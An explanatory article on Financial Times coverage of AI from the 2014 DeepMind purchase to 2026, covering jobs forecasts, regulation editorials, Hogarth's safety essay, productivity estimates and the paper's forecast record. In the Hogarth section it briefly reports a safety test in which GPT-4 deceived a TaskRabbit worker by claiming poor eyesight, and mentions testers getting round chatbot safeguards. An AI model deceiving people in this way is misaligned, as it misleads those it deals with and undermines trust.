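# The Financial Times on AI: framing and forecasts from the DeepMind purchase to generative AI

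## How did the Financial Times describe AI between 2014 and 2022?

The Financial Times (FT) is a London daily newspaper that covers business, finance and politics. It was founded in 1888, and the Japanese media group Nikkei bought it in 2015. Its readers are largely executives, investors, bankers and officials, so its reporters tend to focus on the companies that sell a new technology and how those companies are funded.

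The Financial Times covers AI in four kinds of article. In news reports and interviews, staff journalists set out what happened and who said what. Unsigned editorials give the newspaper's own view. Signed columns each give the opinion of one staff writer, who is free to disagree with the editorials. In guest essays, outsiders such as the roboticist Daniela Rus in 2018 and the investor Ian Hogarth in 2023 give their own views.

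The FT had no AI editor until 2023, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator since 1996, came to AI through his writing on growth, trade and inequality. Richard Waters reported on the technology industry from San Francisco. John Thornhill, a former Moscow correspondent and deputy editor, became innovation editor in the second half of the 2010s and writes a column on technology and its social effects. Madhumita Murgia covered European technology before she became the paper's first AI editor.

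### The DeepMind purchase

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company little known outside its field. The Financial Times' *Google buys UK artificial intelligence start-up* (2014) appeared on 26 January without a byline and relied on two people familiar with the deal. One of them put the price at around £300m ($500m) and said Google had moved "extremely quickly" to beat Facebook. DeepMind had not launched a product. Google wanted its staff and machine learning, which the article described as a way for computers to teach themselves new capabilities without human input.

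Nearly everything else in the article is about business. It reported that this was Google's largest European acquisition, that Google had paid $3.2bn for the smart-home company Nest earlier the same month, that Facebook had just set up an AI team and that IBM was putting $1bn into its Watson computing project. The reporters had little information about DeepMind itself beyond job advertisements and company filings. The only indication of where the technology might lead came from Larry Wasserman, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. After meeting the company in 2012, he had blogged that it was "trying to build a system that thinks". He thought this sounded crazy until Shane Legg, one of the founders, told him which billionaires had invested.

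Other outlets reported different prices. The news agency AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) said Google had confirmed the deal without giving a price, and cited reports of $400m to $500m. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gave a figure a third above the FT's, or roughly $650m at the exchange rate of the day. A year later the FT also used £400m, so its first figure was probably too low. The FT also gave 2012 as the year of DeepMind's founding, while City A.M. gave 2011 and a later FT profile gave 2010. Such errors are to be expected with a company that had worked in secret.

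The Information, a technology news site that the FT credited with earlier details of the deal, had reported that Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. The FT's article didn't mention the board. Sellers rarely ask a buyer to limit how it uses their product, and this request was the only sign in the deal that the founders took the technology's dangers seriously. The FT's account that Sunday of a race between two advertising companies for scarce engineers was accurate but incomplete.

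The article contains one forecast. DeepMind had said its first products would be in games, ecommerce and simulations, and the reporters thought these unlikely to reach the market in their existing form after the sale. They were right: games became the laboratory's test bed, and its commercial work went into Google's own services. Nothing in the article prepared readers for what DeepMind became. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) gives its two best-known results: AlphaGo, which in 2016 became the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting a protein's structure. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who still runs the company, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the protein work. Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI group in 2023 and now relies on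 it for its Gemini models.

### Machines and jobs

Within a fortnight of the DeepMind report, Wolf wrote a column, also carried by The Irish Times, on how clever machines would affect incomes. It set out the argument of *The Second Machine Age*, a book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The number of transistors on a chip had doubled at least every two years for half a century. Such growth looks manageable for a long time and then becomes enormous, like the grains of rice in the old story that double with each square of a chessboard. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought machine intelligence was now making such leaps, and that machines would soon replace much routine brainwork, as they had clerical work.

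Wolf questioned this on economic grounds. If the machines were so good, productivity should have been rising quickly, but US output per hour was growing at a mediocre rate after a better spell around 2000. The book's answer was that official figures miss a great deal, including free services such as Wikipedia, entertainment that people make for one another, and wholly new goods. For example, nobody could buy an iPhone at any price before June 2007, so no price index recorded its fall from an infinite price to an ordinary one. Wolf found this quite plausible. He was more worried about who would gain, since the top 1 per cent of Americans had taken 22 per cent of all income in 2012, more than double their share in the 1980s.

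*Enslave the robots and free the poor* (2014), Wolf's follow-up of 11 February, contains the easiest forecast to check. It cites an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk from automation. They expected computers to "mainly substitute for low-skill and low-wage jobs" in the near future, with transport, logistics, office support and factory work most exposed and highly skilled, highly paid work least exposed. Wolf concluded that inequality would get worse, and added that if they were right, it might already be too late to retrain anybody much over 18.

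The order turned out largely wrong. The language models of the following decade were good at drafting, translating, programming and analysis, much of which is graduate work, while people still did most of the lorry driving and hotel cleaning. The list has been right only about office support. Many readers took the 47 per cent figure as a forecast of job losses, but it measured what machines might technically be able to do, so the absence of mass unemployment twelve years later does not refute it. Wolf hedged somewhat by writing that nobody knew what skills employers would want in three decades, and that remark has held up better than the estimate he borrowed.

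The rest of Wolf's argument did not depend on which jobs disappeared first. He considered a model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff in which robots make later generations poorer because income moves from young workers to the robots' mostly retired owners, who save less, and investment falls. He called the model ingenious but thought a painful period of layoffs, or unskilled wages below any acceptable minimum, was more likely. He proposed a basic income for every adult, taxes on pollution and on rents from land and intellectual property, and an automatic share for the state in the income from the intellectual property it protects. He wrote that a society of a few winners and many losers "would be a choice not a destiny". By the end of 2022, no large economy had adopted a basic income, and the pressure Wolf had in mind had not arrived either.

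The blog post *and technology makes concern for inequality even more significant* (2014) quotes another FT article, from about March of that year, which described two possible futures. Machines could take over the boring parts of a job and free people for better work, or they could leave many workers "on the scrap heap altogether". In 2015, the Financial Times and McKinsey business book prize went to Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, whose subtitle warns of a jobless future, according to the World Economic Forum's *Will we see a ‘rise of the robots’?* (2015). The seven judges included outsiders such as Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, so the prize is weak evidence of the newspaper's own view.

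By 2018 the mood had changed. In a long feature, *Artificial intelligence*, Waters (2018) returned to the same image: "The human race is not on the scrapheap after all." He reported that most AI experts expected people to keep a role alongside the machines in "hybrid systems" that would need careful design. He added "at least not yet", and the expectation, qualified in that way, has held so far.

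That March the paper's weekend magazine had carried a guest essay with a similar message, *Rise of the robots*, in which the MIT roboticist Rus (2018) urged readers to collaborate with AI rather than compete with it. She argued that earlier transitions had been hard on a whole generation, but that many of the displaced eventually found other work, and that roughly a third of new jobs had not existed, or had barely existed, 25 years before. This is evidence that economies create unforeseen jobs, but it cannot establish that people will be the ones to do them, which is the point in dispute if machines replace thinking as well as physical labour. Her examples of new occupations included data scientists and app developers, whose work is close to the kind of screen work at which later AI systems became strongest.

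### From Atari to language models

The FT's readers followed the technical side of AI mostly through Murad Ahmed, then its European technology correspondent. He interviewed Hassabis over dim sum for *Lunch with the FT* (2015) and described how DeepMind's program learned the arcade game Space Invaders, playing hopelessly at first but shooting with great accuracy within hours. Ahmed overstated the program's ability when he concluded that the machine solves problems faster and better than any human. DeepMind's own results, published in *Nature* in February 2015, covered 49 Atari games, and on 20 of them the program scored less than three-quarters of what a professional tester did.

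Ahmed better explained why arcade games mattered to the company. Hassabis wanted "general" systems that would take in unstructured information and decide for themselves, unlike "narrow" AI, which handles one kind of task. He had disliked the narrow approach since he was a student at Cambridge, when he walked out of a lecture after telling his friends that it was brainwashing them. Ahmed also asked when the algorithms would start writing their own code. Hassabis compared his systems to a brain rewiring itself but gave no date. In February 2022, DeepMind announced AlphaCode, a program that writes code at the level of an average entrant in programming contests.

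AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In the Financial Times' *AlphaGo背后的人脑* ("The human brain behind AlphaGo"), a profile that circulated in a bilingual version, Hassabis says in Seoul that many people had expected the feat to take at least another ten years. Experts had underestimated the pace of change in this case, whereas most of the jobs coverage risked overestimating it. The profile describes Hassabis as a "modern polymath", chess prodigy, programmer, games designer and neuroscientist, which repeats Ahmed's lunch interview almost word for word and shows how little the paper's framing had changed in a year. It portrays the founder vividly but explains much less about how the program had learned to play Go.

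The Financial Times' *Genius Makers, by Cade Metz*, a review of a 2021 history of the field, described a long feud between two "tribes" of researchers. One side hoped to write down the rules of intelligence as symbols and logic. The other trained neural networks, programs that adjust millions of internal numbers until their answers improve. By 2021 the second tribe had won the industry over, and the reviewer treated its success as a counter-revolution "already transforming the world".

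Thornhill (2022), in *Smarter machines risk creating dumber humans*, wrote that OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 had stunned many users in 2020 by quickly producing plausible text, and that such models had since grown and spread to computer code, images and video. He described them as fast auto-complete that picks up patterns of words in huge collections of text and reproduces them on demand, with no preferences, memory or sense of identity. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior Google researcher, asked the company's LaMDA chatbot how he could know that it had an inner life, it replied that he would have to take its word for it. Agüera y Arcas concluded that LaMDA was "bullshitting". This was a sound warning against taking a chatbot's account of itself at face value, but Thornhill's description of what the technology could do soon became dated. Auto-complete suggests a limit on reasoning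 that later models passed, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory across conversations in 2024.

### Danger and control

Ahmed opened their lunch by asking Hassabis whether his work would lead to human extinction. The physicist Stephen Hawking had written the year before that AI might be the last big event in human history. Hassabis replied that such a danger was "very, very far in the future" from a program that plays Pong, and that for now such fears were "science fiction stories". He thought that within four, five or ten years researchers would know much more about what the systems do and how to give them the right goals.

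That ten-year window closed in 2025. Researchers learned a great deal, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to specify a powerful system's goals. Hassabis also talks differently now. In a conversation hosted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for fast-moving regulation. He thought that in ten years people would see that they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity", meaning the approach to a point where AI advances faster than people can follow. Although his 2015 reassurance was fair about the Atari program, it was a poor guide to how much time was left.

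At the lunch, Hassabis also told the FT that he was interviewing philosophers and experts for the ethics board. He would not name them, but he expected the board to rule out any military uses. That expectation was not met. Google never published the board's membership, and in February 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons. Ahmed pressed Hassabis on whether an independent company would have kept better control of its creation. Hassabis replied that he cared more about research than about building a business, which did not answer the question about control.

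In October 2016, shortly after Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body to study the technology's benefits and risks, the Financial Times published an editorial on regulation. The editorial, which survives in a bilingual copy as *人工智能需要理性监管* (2016) ("Artificial intelligence needs sensible regulation"), welcomed the research but rejected the idea that the industry should regulate itself. It granted that technology companies understood AI best and had reason to fear clumsy rules. But it argued that companies with a direct stake could not be immune to commercial interest or to their researchers' enthusiasm, and that an industry-led regulator would look like a way to write favourable rules. It cited a Microsoft chatbot that had run out of control on Twitter and a crash involving a self-driving Tesla as examples of algorithms without enough supervision.

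The editorial writers wanted an independent partnership of public and private bodies, modelled on Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The comparison is a little confused, because that authority is a public regulator with the legal power to license clinics and embryo research, which makes it much stronger than a partnership. Britain had created neither a partnership nor a regulator of this kind for AI by 2022. To show how worried the public was, the writers cited a survey in which 60 per cent of respondents expected intelligent machines to mean fewer jobs within a decade. When that decade ended in October 2026, more people were in work in both Britain and the United States than at its start, though machines may still have held the number down.

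Aliya Ram and Waters later reported on a particular case of what the editorial writers had argued in general. DeepMind had built Streams, an app for monitoring kidney patients, and Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law by testing it with the records of 1.6 million patients who had not been told. By the time of the FT report, DeepMind had a separate ethics panel for its health work, published its contracts and left hospitals in control of their data. According to Privacy International's summary of the report, *DeepMind ethics panel warns of potential for Alphabet monetisation demands*, these safeguards would last only as long as Alphabet, Google's parent company, was willing to keep them. The warning proved correct within months, when Google announced in November 2018 that it would absorb DeepMind's health team, and the panel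 came to an end.

Thornhill's column of 15 September 2022 described the same problem on a larger scale. At the time, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI limited their models to known users, while Meta and the research group EleutherAI shared theirs more widely, which helped outsiders find flaws but also let unscrupulous people use them. Thornhill's hopeful evidence was narrow, coming from a co-founder of SambaNova Systems, which sells AI systems, and from one of its customers, a Hungarian bank. The critics he cited were independent of the industry. Carissa Véliz of Oxford University compared false text to counterfeit money, saying a currency can survive a little of it but collapses when there is more fake money than real. She wanted models to undergo randomised trials before release, as medicines do. A Stanford institute wanted an expert review board to agree standards for access. Neither safeguard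 existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public eleven weeks later.

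## How did it describe AI's dangers and economic effects after ChatGPT?

On 13 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Financial Times' weekend magazine published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a long guest essay warning that AI might destroy the human race. Ian Hogarth (2023), who wrote it, had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He also co-wrote an annual report on the state of the field. He told readers about both his inside knowledge and his financial stake.

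Hogarth begins at a dinner in London, where he asked an AI researcher how far away artificial general intelligence (AGI) was. He defines AGI as a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and do any task that humans can. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth acknowledges that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. He uses "God-like AI" to mean a more advanced system, a superintelligence that develops without supervision and can transform the world around it. He was angry that a few private companies could decide to build it without asking anybody else.

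### Hogarth's argument

His main evidence for how fast AI is advancing is the growth of "compute", the processing power used to train a model. By his figures, the largest model of 2012 took about 10,000 trillion operations to train and the largest of 2022 took about a trillion trillion, a hundred million times as many. Training data grew over the same decade from 150GB of labelled pictures to 45,000GB, which he calls the entire internet. The growth was real, but "the entire internet" is an exaggeration, since 45,000GB would fit on a few large hard drives.

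Hogarth thought AI models' abilities jumped sharply as the models grew. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10 per cent on the US bar exam and GPT-4 in the top 10 per cent. Eric Martínez re-examined that result in 2024 and put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile, which is still a large jump. Hogarth also described a safety test in which GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. Researchers had set the model this task and carried out steps on the web for it. The test therefore showed that GPT-4 could deceive someone, but it was much weaker evidence about whether GPT-4 would do so unprompted.

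The second part of Hogarth's argument concerns alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that match human values. He and his co-author had counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main AGI laboratories in 2021. They made up 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and about 7 per cent of OpenAI's. Although Anthropic had 42 per cent of its team on the problem, he still thought it was caught in the same race. The figures were two years old and covered staff rather than budgets, but neither limitation easily explains such a wide gap. He considered most of the progress cosmetic, because companies could stop a chatbot from giving some harmful answers while determined testers kept finding ways round the restrictions. Physicists could show before the first nuclear test in 1945 that the bomb was almost certain not to ignite the atmosphere, but nobody could do an equivalent calculation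 for a large language model.

Drawing on conversations with industry leaders, Hogarth gave three reasons why people who saw the danger carried on: they believed success would be hugely good for humanity, they thought the result would be better if they controlled it, and they wanted a place in history. Growing investment added to the pressure to continue. DeepMind had raised $23m in 2012, when it was the only AGI start-up, whereas at least eight organisations were raising a combined $20bn in 2023. Researchers also told him they feared China would build AGI first. He thought this unlikely because the US restricted chip sales and the Communist party wouldn't tolerate a company with that much power. China has not overtaken the American laboratories, though its models have stayed closer behind than he implied.

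Hogarth wanted narrow AI tools to go through something like the trials for new medicines, and attempts at God-like AI to face rules as strict as those for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In a thought experiment called the Island, researchers would do all work on God-like AI at one sealed, heavily guarded site, and could release a system commercially only when it was provably safe. Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network is safe, so this would in practice have banned commercial release indefinitely. He cited Cern, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory, as a precedent for removing the profit motive. He also asked legislators to question AI leaders under oath, governments to control access to the newest chips before the end of 2023, and the laboratories to co-ordinate more closely or merge.

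### What came of the proposals

The sworn questioning came first, on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. Nothing suggests that the essay was the reason. The US government tightened its limits on chip sales to China that October, but no government capped how many chips American laboratories could buy. Neither the Cern for AGI nor the Island has been created, and the leading laboratories have not merged.

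On 18 June 2023, the British government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that Hogarth would chair a new body for AI safety research, reporting to the prime minister, with an initial £100m. AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. This partly met his demand that outsiders see evidence about the systems, but the access was voluntary. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), a government register, records that he sold his shares in Anthropic and three other AI companies at their June 2023 value so that he could not profit from what happened after he took the post.

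The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute. The government has since scrapped the ministry that set it up, but the institute remains, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). So the most successful proposal was the one that required the least of the companies. Hogarth had half expected this. He wrote that the race would probably continue and that it would likely take a catastrophe to wake up the public and governments. He also forecast that models trained in 2024 would use up to 100 times the compute of the largest models at the time, but no model from that year is known to have come close.

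### Present and future harms

A week after the essay, Thornhill (2023) wrote about the same debate in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*. He borrowed a distinction from the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas between an "AI safety crowd" and an "AI ethics crowd". The first group sees the technology itself as the problem and looks for a technical solution. The second thinks AI can be understood only in its social and economic setting, and worries about corporate power, inequality and polluted public information. Tasioulas thought the two groups were mostly arguing about different things.

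Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected superhuman AI to kill everyone and was willing to consider air strikes on data centres that defied a ban. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers replied that AGI might never exist, and that talk of a "fantasised AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" distracted people from what companies were already doing. Thornhill argued that existing regulators should apply the law on privacy, competition and human rights to AI now, while governments debated more radical measures for later. He called Hogarth's Cern plan smart but could not see how anyone would create such an agency quickly.

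His column also shows how much his view had changed. In September 2022 he had described language models as fast auto-complete. Seven months later, he reported an AI company founder's view that AGI by 2030 was no longer "absolutely crazy".

The two camps overlap more than their labels suggest. Hogarth thought the danger came largely from a social cause, competition for money and prestige, and he quoted with approval Gebru's advice to build well-defined systems instead of a God. The camps disagree about how soon to expect AGI, and therefore about how to divide limited political attention. The ethics side had some reason to worry about its share. When the British institute changed its name in 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias.

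The FT continued to cover both. *AI executives warn its threat to humanity rivals 'pandemics and nuclear war'* (Criddle, 2023) reported the extinction warning that the heads of the main laboratories signed that May. Murgia, the AI editor and a contributor to the paper's yes-or-no forecasts, wrote more about people already living with the technology. Her book *Code Dependent* (2024) includes a British poet whose face someone had put into pornographic images, a mother in Amsterdam whose sons the authorities had listed as likely offenders, a courier in Pittsburgh who built a tool to check whether Uber Eats was underpaying for distance, and a doctor in rural India who uses AI to screen for tuberculosis. Cases like these show how a system harms or helps a person and that the person often can't find anyone to appeal to, but they can't show how common the harm is.

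The problem of appealing AI decisions was still unresolved in 2026. The Financial Times opinion article *How to close AI's accountability loophole* (28 May) pointed out that US authorities can use error-prone AI to deny someone benefits without explaining the decision or providing a human to appeal to. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the court first had to decide whether a chatbot was a product.

### Editorials and columns on regulation

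The FT's own view changed little after 2016, when it rejected self-regulation by the AI industry. QOSHE, a site that lists opinion articles, gives the summary lines of several FT editorials on AI from spring 2026. On 17 April, after Anthropic restricted its new model Mythos because of its hacking ability, the FT argued that America was "putting too much trust in the AI industry's ability to police itself". On 27 May, under a headline about preventing a "Chernobyl moment", it called a proposed White House order on testing the most advanced models a significant first step.

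The FT wanted AI models tested, but the government soon intervened more than it had asked, and in a form it disliked. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump delayed an order for a voluntary reporting system, then issued a slimmer one that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and that on 12 June his administration put Anthropic's two newest models under export controls. Four days later an FT editorial called the controls capricious and the approach opaque. This was consistent with wanting tests, since a company can prepare for a published test but not for a sudden order. The administration had also discarded an existing scheme that it could have used. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes this Biden-era scheme, under which the Commerce Department would have collected the results of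 safety tests on advanced models.

Signed columns took a wider range of positions. In 2025 Lex, the FT's investment column, argued in *It is time AI started to play by the rules* that shareholders should welcome New York's AI safety bill, because owning a company that causes a systemic disaster is bad business. Lex reported that a lobby group wanted to exempt developers with AI revenue of $50bn or less, which would have excluded OpenAI, Meta and Google. Another columnist argued in *AI companies are just companies* that rules should target specific physical, digital, psychological or financial harms and should not protect particular jobs.

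A third writer thought efforts to regulate AI for safety were hopeless. *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* (2026) blamed the mismatch between global companies and national governments, and a public that didn't know enough to push for rules. The columnist was especially critical of humanities academics who still dismissed AI as "glorified autocomplete".

In *The threat and promise of artificial intelligence* (May 2023), Wolf compared humanity to Doctor Faustus and concluded that nobody would halt the AI revolution. He thought AI much harder to regulate than drugs, which have a known target, the human body, and a known goal. In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (June 2026), he wrote that AI was definitely dangerous and that governments should try to regulate it but would probably fail. A week later, in *We have to manage the AI revolution*, he called for a global agreement,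 criminal and civil liability for owners and managers, and testing before release on the model of medicines. He did not explain how such testing would overcome his 2023 objection, given that a general-purpose model has no single outcome to measure in the way that a drug trial can measure blood pressure.

### Jobs

Wolf's 2023 column also reversed his earlier forecast. In 2014 he had relied on an estimate that automation would mainly affect low-skill, low-wage work. He now cited Goldman Sachs, whose analysts thought AI could automate 18 per cent of work worldwide and put the exposed share of US work at between 15 and 35 per cent. Office, legal, architecture and engineering jobs were the most vulnerable, and construction and maintenance jobs the least. Wolf now saw a danger that well-educated people would lose social status, and he noted that they can vote, unlike the horses that engines had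 replaced.

He later said that gardener was probably the safest job in the world. Tim Harford, the FT's "Undercover Economist", recalled this in *Whose job is safe from AI?* and added that the next morning the paper had run an article on automated irrigation, pest detectors and laser scarecrows.

In 2025 John Burn-Murdoch, the paper's chief data reporter, used US employment data to check what had happened to the jobs on such lists. He found that the numbers of accounting clerks, insurance underwriters, travel agents and legal secretaries had all stayed within their usual range, although language models could do nearly all their daily tasks. Only the numbers of writers and software developers had fallen sharply below trend over two years. Other jobs in computing, publishing and marketing had not, which is evidence against a general slump in those industries.

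To explain the difference, he used a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. The study found that a model's success depends less on a task's intellectual difficulty than on how long it takes a person and how "messy" it is, meaning how much it involves shifting goals and several streams of information. Secretarial work is messier than writing code or copy, which Burn-Murdoch thought might give administrative assistants "a year or two's head start". Task length has quickly become less of an obstacle since then. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. But these were largely software tasks with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about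 messy work.

Part of the fall among programmers may have had another cause. Deloitte's *Is AI driving unemployment?* cites Burn-Murdoch's own analysis of millions of job adverts, in which the hiring slowdown began in mid-2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, as US interest rates were rising. FlowingData's *Young workers not replaced yet* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, the FT's figures showed no link between a job's exposure to AI and how young people entering work were faring.

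That October, Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor, the employment columnist, started a weekly newsletter on AI and work, as Roush (2025) reported in *FT is launching an AI newsletter*. According to Project Liberty's *The AI jobs crisis*, O'Connor thinks AI is more likely to raise productivity than to replace workers. Burn-Murdoch made the fullest case for calm on 25 April 2026, in *What the AI ‘jobpocalypse’ narrative misses*. He argued that whether a machine can do a task is a poor guide to what will happen to jobs. If people want much more of something once it gets cheaper, employment can rise, as it did in web development. Rules and insurance can protect a job, as they protect radiologists. Jobs can also be lost indirectly. Bank tellers survived the cash machine, but the smartphone then made the branch unnecessary. So far, the occupations most exposed to AI had been as likely to grow as to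 shrink.

Other people's forecasts in the FT were much bolder. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, told the newspaper in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, according to The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026). His deadline falls between February and August 2027, and automation on that scale has not appeared yet. In *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), HRD America put US unemployment at 4.0 per cent, with hiring stalled.

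Research from 2026 supports Burn-Murdoch on total employment but makes his position on young workers easier to challenge. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) reported in September that analysts saw no AI-driven surge in US job losses. But in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The two results are compatible because an occupation can stay the same size while it stops hiring beginners. The Banque de France described much the same pattern in October, with permanent hiring of young people down more in exposed occupations and no discernible fall in total headcount.

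Whether AI caused the gap is less clear. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* compares the Stanford work with a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment had risen less for workers more exposed to AI. Their survey was public but much smaller than the Stanford team's payroll data, which makes it hard to isolate young workers in particular jobs. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found a steeper fall in adverts for exposed occupations, but dated its start to 2022, before ChatGPT, and thought interest rates fitted the timing better. Burn-Murdoch made the same point about job adverts. Interest rates explain the start of the fall better than they explain why the gap among young workers was still there four years later.

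### Productivity

The FT's writers also reported very different estimates of AI's effect on growth. Wolf wrote in 2023 that Goldman's analysts thought generative AI might add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. The Financial Times' *How to get big numbers when predicting AI’s effect on growth* explains how the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far smaller estimate. He expected companies to use AI profitably on about 5 per cent of tasks over a decade, and to save around 15 per cent of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives 0.75 per cent over the whole decade, while Goldman's figure would compound to about 16 per cent if it lasted ten years. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but most of the gap comes from how many tasks each side expects AI to take on, and how soon.

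In 2015 Wolf wrote a generally sceptical article about what new technologies would do for productivity. After hearing Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Davos, he admitted in *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think* (Wolf, 2025) that the next few years "might at last prove me wrong".

A year later Brynjolfsson, whose book had prompted Wolf's doubts in 2014, wrote in the FT that AI's productivity gains were starting to show. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, up from an earlier average of 1.4 per cent. Officials had revised the number of new jobs down by about 403,000 while output stayed strong, so each worker had produced more. The increase is close to what Goldman had predicted, but one good year is weak evidence,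 and the calculation cannot separate AI's effect from that of anything else that lets companies produce more with fewer people.

By June 2026 Wolf was still undecided. He cited Burn-Murdoch's finding that AI had greatly increased the supply of apps but not their use, and that the gains were larger in the early stages of software development than in finished products. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described research with similar results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. In that research, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Wolf nonetheless wanted governments to prepare to share out a good part of any extra income, because it might be too late if they waited for proof. The newspaper's editorial of 10 June, however, called one such scheme, Trump's plan for an AI fund, good politics but bad economics.

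### The licence with OpenAI

The FT has had a commercial interest in AI since 29 April 2024, when it announced a licensing agreement with OpenAI. The deal lets ChatGPT show attributed summaries, quotations and links from FT journalism, and lets OpenAI use that journalism to improve its models. The newspaper already paid for the business version of ChatGPT. Neither side published the price of the deal, so readers cannot judge how much the money matters to the FT.

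There is no good evidence that the deal has softened the coverage. After the deal, Lex attacked an exemption that would have helped OpenAI, the opinion pages discussed a lawsuit against the company, and the editorial writers said the industry could not police itself. These pieces rule out a ban on criticism, but the deal could still have a subtler influence on which stories editors pursue. Detecting this would require comparing the paper's treatment of OpenAI with its treatment of Google and Anthropic before and after April 2024, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The conflict of interest is clearest on copyright, because any newspaper that sells its archive gains if AI companies have to pay for what they use.

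## Were its forecasts about AI products and companies right?

Every December the FT publishes a list of forecasts in which named writers answer yes-or-no questions about the coming year. There are usually 20 questions, each answered with a paragraph of reasoning, and readers can compete by answering the same ones. A year later, an editor counts the paper's wrong answers in the introduction to the next list. This makes the lists the easiest of the FT's forecasts to check, but for years they had no questions about AI.

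### How the paper keeps score

These are the paper's own counts for nine of the years.

| Year forecast | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6 or 7 of 16 | 38–44% |
| 2017 | 4 of 19 | 21% |
| 2019 | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| 2020 | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| 2021 | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| 2022 | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| 2023 | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| 2024 | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| 2025 | 7 of 20 | 35% |

In the Financial Times' *Forecasting the world in 2026* (2025), Neil Buckley, who introduces the lists of forecasts, called the seven errors for 2025 "our worst tally ever", but 2016 was worse as a share of questions. One forecast for 2016 was that virtual reality would become popular. Robert Armstrong, who reviewed it, couldn't decide whether the success of Pokémon Go, a phone game that puts cartoon monsters into the camera's view of the street, made it right, so the error count for 2016 is uncertain.

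Other rulings were also matters of judgement. According to the Financial Times' *Forecasting the world in 2018*, the judges threw out a question about North Korean missiles because they could not settle it as a yes or a no, leaving only 19 for 2017. The paper grades its own forecasts, but it sometimes marks them wrong. For example, the Financial Times' *FT writers’ predictions for the world in 2023* (2023) marked the science writer Clive Cookson wrong for expecting a Covid variant more infectious than Omicron, although sub-variants had appeared.

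From 2020 to 2025 the writers got 92 of 120 answers right, or 77 per cent. If they had a steady 77 per cent chance on every question, they would still make seven or more errors in about one year in six, so the rise from three errors in 2023 to seven in 2025 may be bad luck. The chance of that many errors in 2025 was higher than one in six, because several of that year's questions depended on Donald Trump and could go wrong together.

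A yes or no also doesn't show how sure the writer was. Suppose two forecasters both answer yes and the event happens, but one was 55 per cent sure and the other 95 per cent. The FT would give them the same mark. Forecasting researchers often use the squared error instead: they subtract the stated probability from 1 if the event happened, or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The first forecaster's error is 0.45 squared, or 0.2025, and the second's is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. If the event had not happened, the errors would have been 0.3025 and 0.9025. A more confident forecaster therefore has a smaller error when right and a much larger one when wrong, and over many questions forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe.

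Some FT writers gave probabilities anyway. Wolf answered no when asked whether Britain would have the slowest growth of the G7 economies in 2018, but put the chance at around one in four. His answer was right, and his probability had a squared error of 0.0625.

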